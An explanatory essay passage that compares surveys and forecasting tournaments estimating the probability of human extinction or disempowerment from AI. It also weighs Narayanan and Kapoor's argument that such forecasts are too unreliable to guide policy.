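Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have been too pessimistic. Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry about them more than others do, and domain experts in earlier research gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Saeri and colleagues also mention tournament forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 that ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though these were for events that kill at least 800 million people.

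The panel's experts read definitions of 24 risks, but they read only a packed description of the safeguards, "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts," which could mean almost any policy. Saeri and colleagues kept this description short because they thought specific figures might anchor people's answers. If support theory is right, naming particular safeguards, such as tests before release or tighter security for AI models, would have further lowered the estimates in the second column.

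### Estimates made since 2025

Much of the debate about AI risk still relies on figures from 2022 and 2023, when AI systems were far less capable. The table lists them with two later results.

| When people answered | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| 2022 | Other AI researchers in the same survey | The same, through failure to control AI | 10% |
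| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| 2023 | Sceptics; concerned participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12%; 20% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10% |
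| February 2026 | 59 people at a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The last row isn't evidence that the risk has risen, because people who attend such a summit are more worried than most AI researchers and the question wasn't limited to AI. AI Impacts' latest answers were nearly two years old when the group published them, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic with slower progress, and another 34% with faster progress. The two surveys' questions are too different to measure any change in opinion.

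Individual researchers have given much higher figures in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the two would combine answers to different questions. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews whose producers admit that their sample isn't representative, partly because those who agreed to talk were mostly people with something to say.

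The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel of experts and superforecasters and scores their answers over time. In late spring 2026, as insider.gr reported from *Bloomberg*, it asked about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. It also asks about less extreme harms under stated conditions. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Questions like these are easier to score than questions about extinction, and the condition makes clear what the forecasters are assuming.

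The panel's results still need careful reading. The forum post *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* corrects a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. The institute had presented it as a probability, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the world most closely matched that scenario. The two can be very different, since an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

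Published figures can also look like new evidence when language models repeat them. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls, so a forecaster who treats them as independent support for 10% may be counting the same people twice.

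Kauk also had each model choose the most likely cause from four: loss of control, competition, organisational failures and malicious use. The models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers and malicious use in almost none. They may still have given malicious use a substantial probability, since a model that considered loss of control 40% likely and each of the others 20% likely would choose loss of control every time. The list had no "other" option, so the results can't show how much of the risk the models would assign to unlisted causes.

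### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or a good forecasting record. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar cases and no comparably strong theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reasons tournament participants gave were much like anyone else's speculation.

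They don't think a good record helps either, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show that the first was better.

That number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only for events with a probability below 1%. Assuming those probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 1%, roughly 800 such events would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. A forecaster who gives 1% to events that are really one in a million is even simpler to check, because if 300 unrelated events each had a 1%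 chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. So researchers can detect a habit of overestimating rare events, but they would need many more questions than most tournaments contain. They still couldn't be sure that a forecaster who avoids this habit elsewhere also avoids it when judging AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, which discourages very low estimates. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and leave them out of their essay. They justify the omission by arguing that people who want to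 restrict AI development should bear the burden of proof.

That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it isn't a way to find the most accurate probability, because someone who looks only for reasons to lower the figure will miss pathways that should raise it.

A reader who commented on the essay objected that claims on both sides are uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but this claim isn't based on a record of similar cases either. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. Another reader pointed out that the probability of catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it, and that forecasters often don't state their assumptions. The two scenarios in the Delphi study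 partly address that complaint.

Even very uncertain estimates can settle some decisions. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% justify it. If the threshold is 2%, a government has to decide which group to believe.
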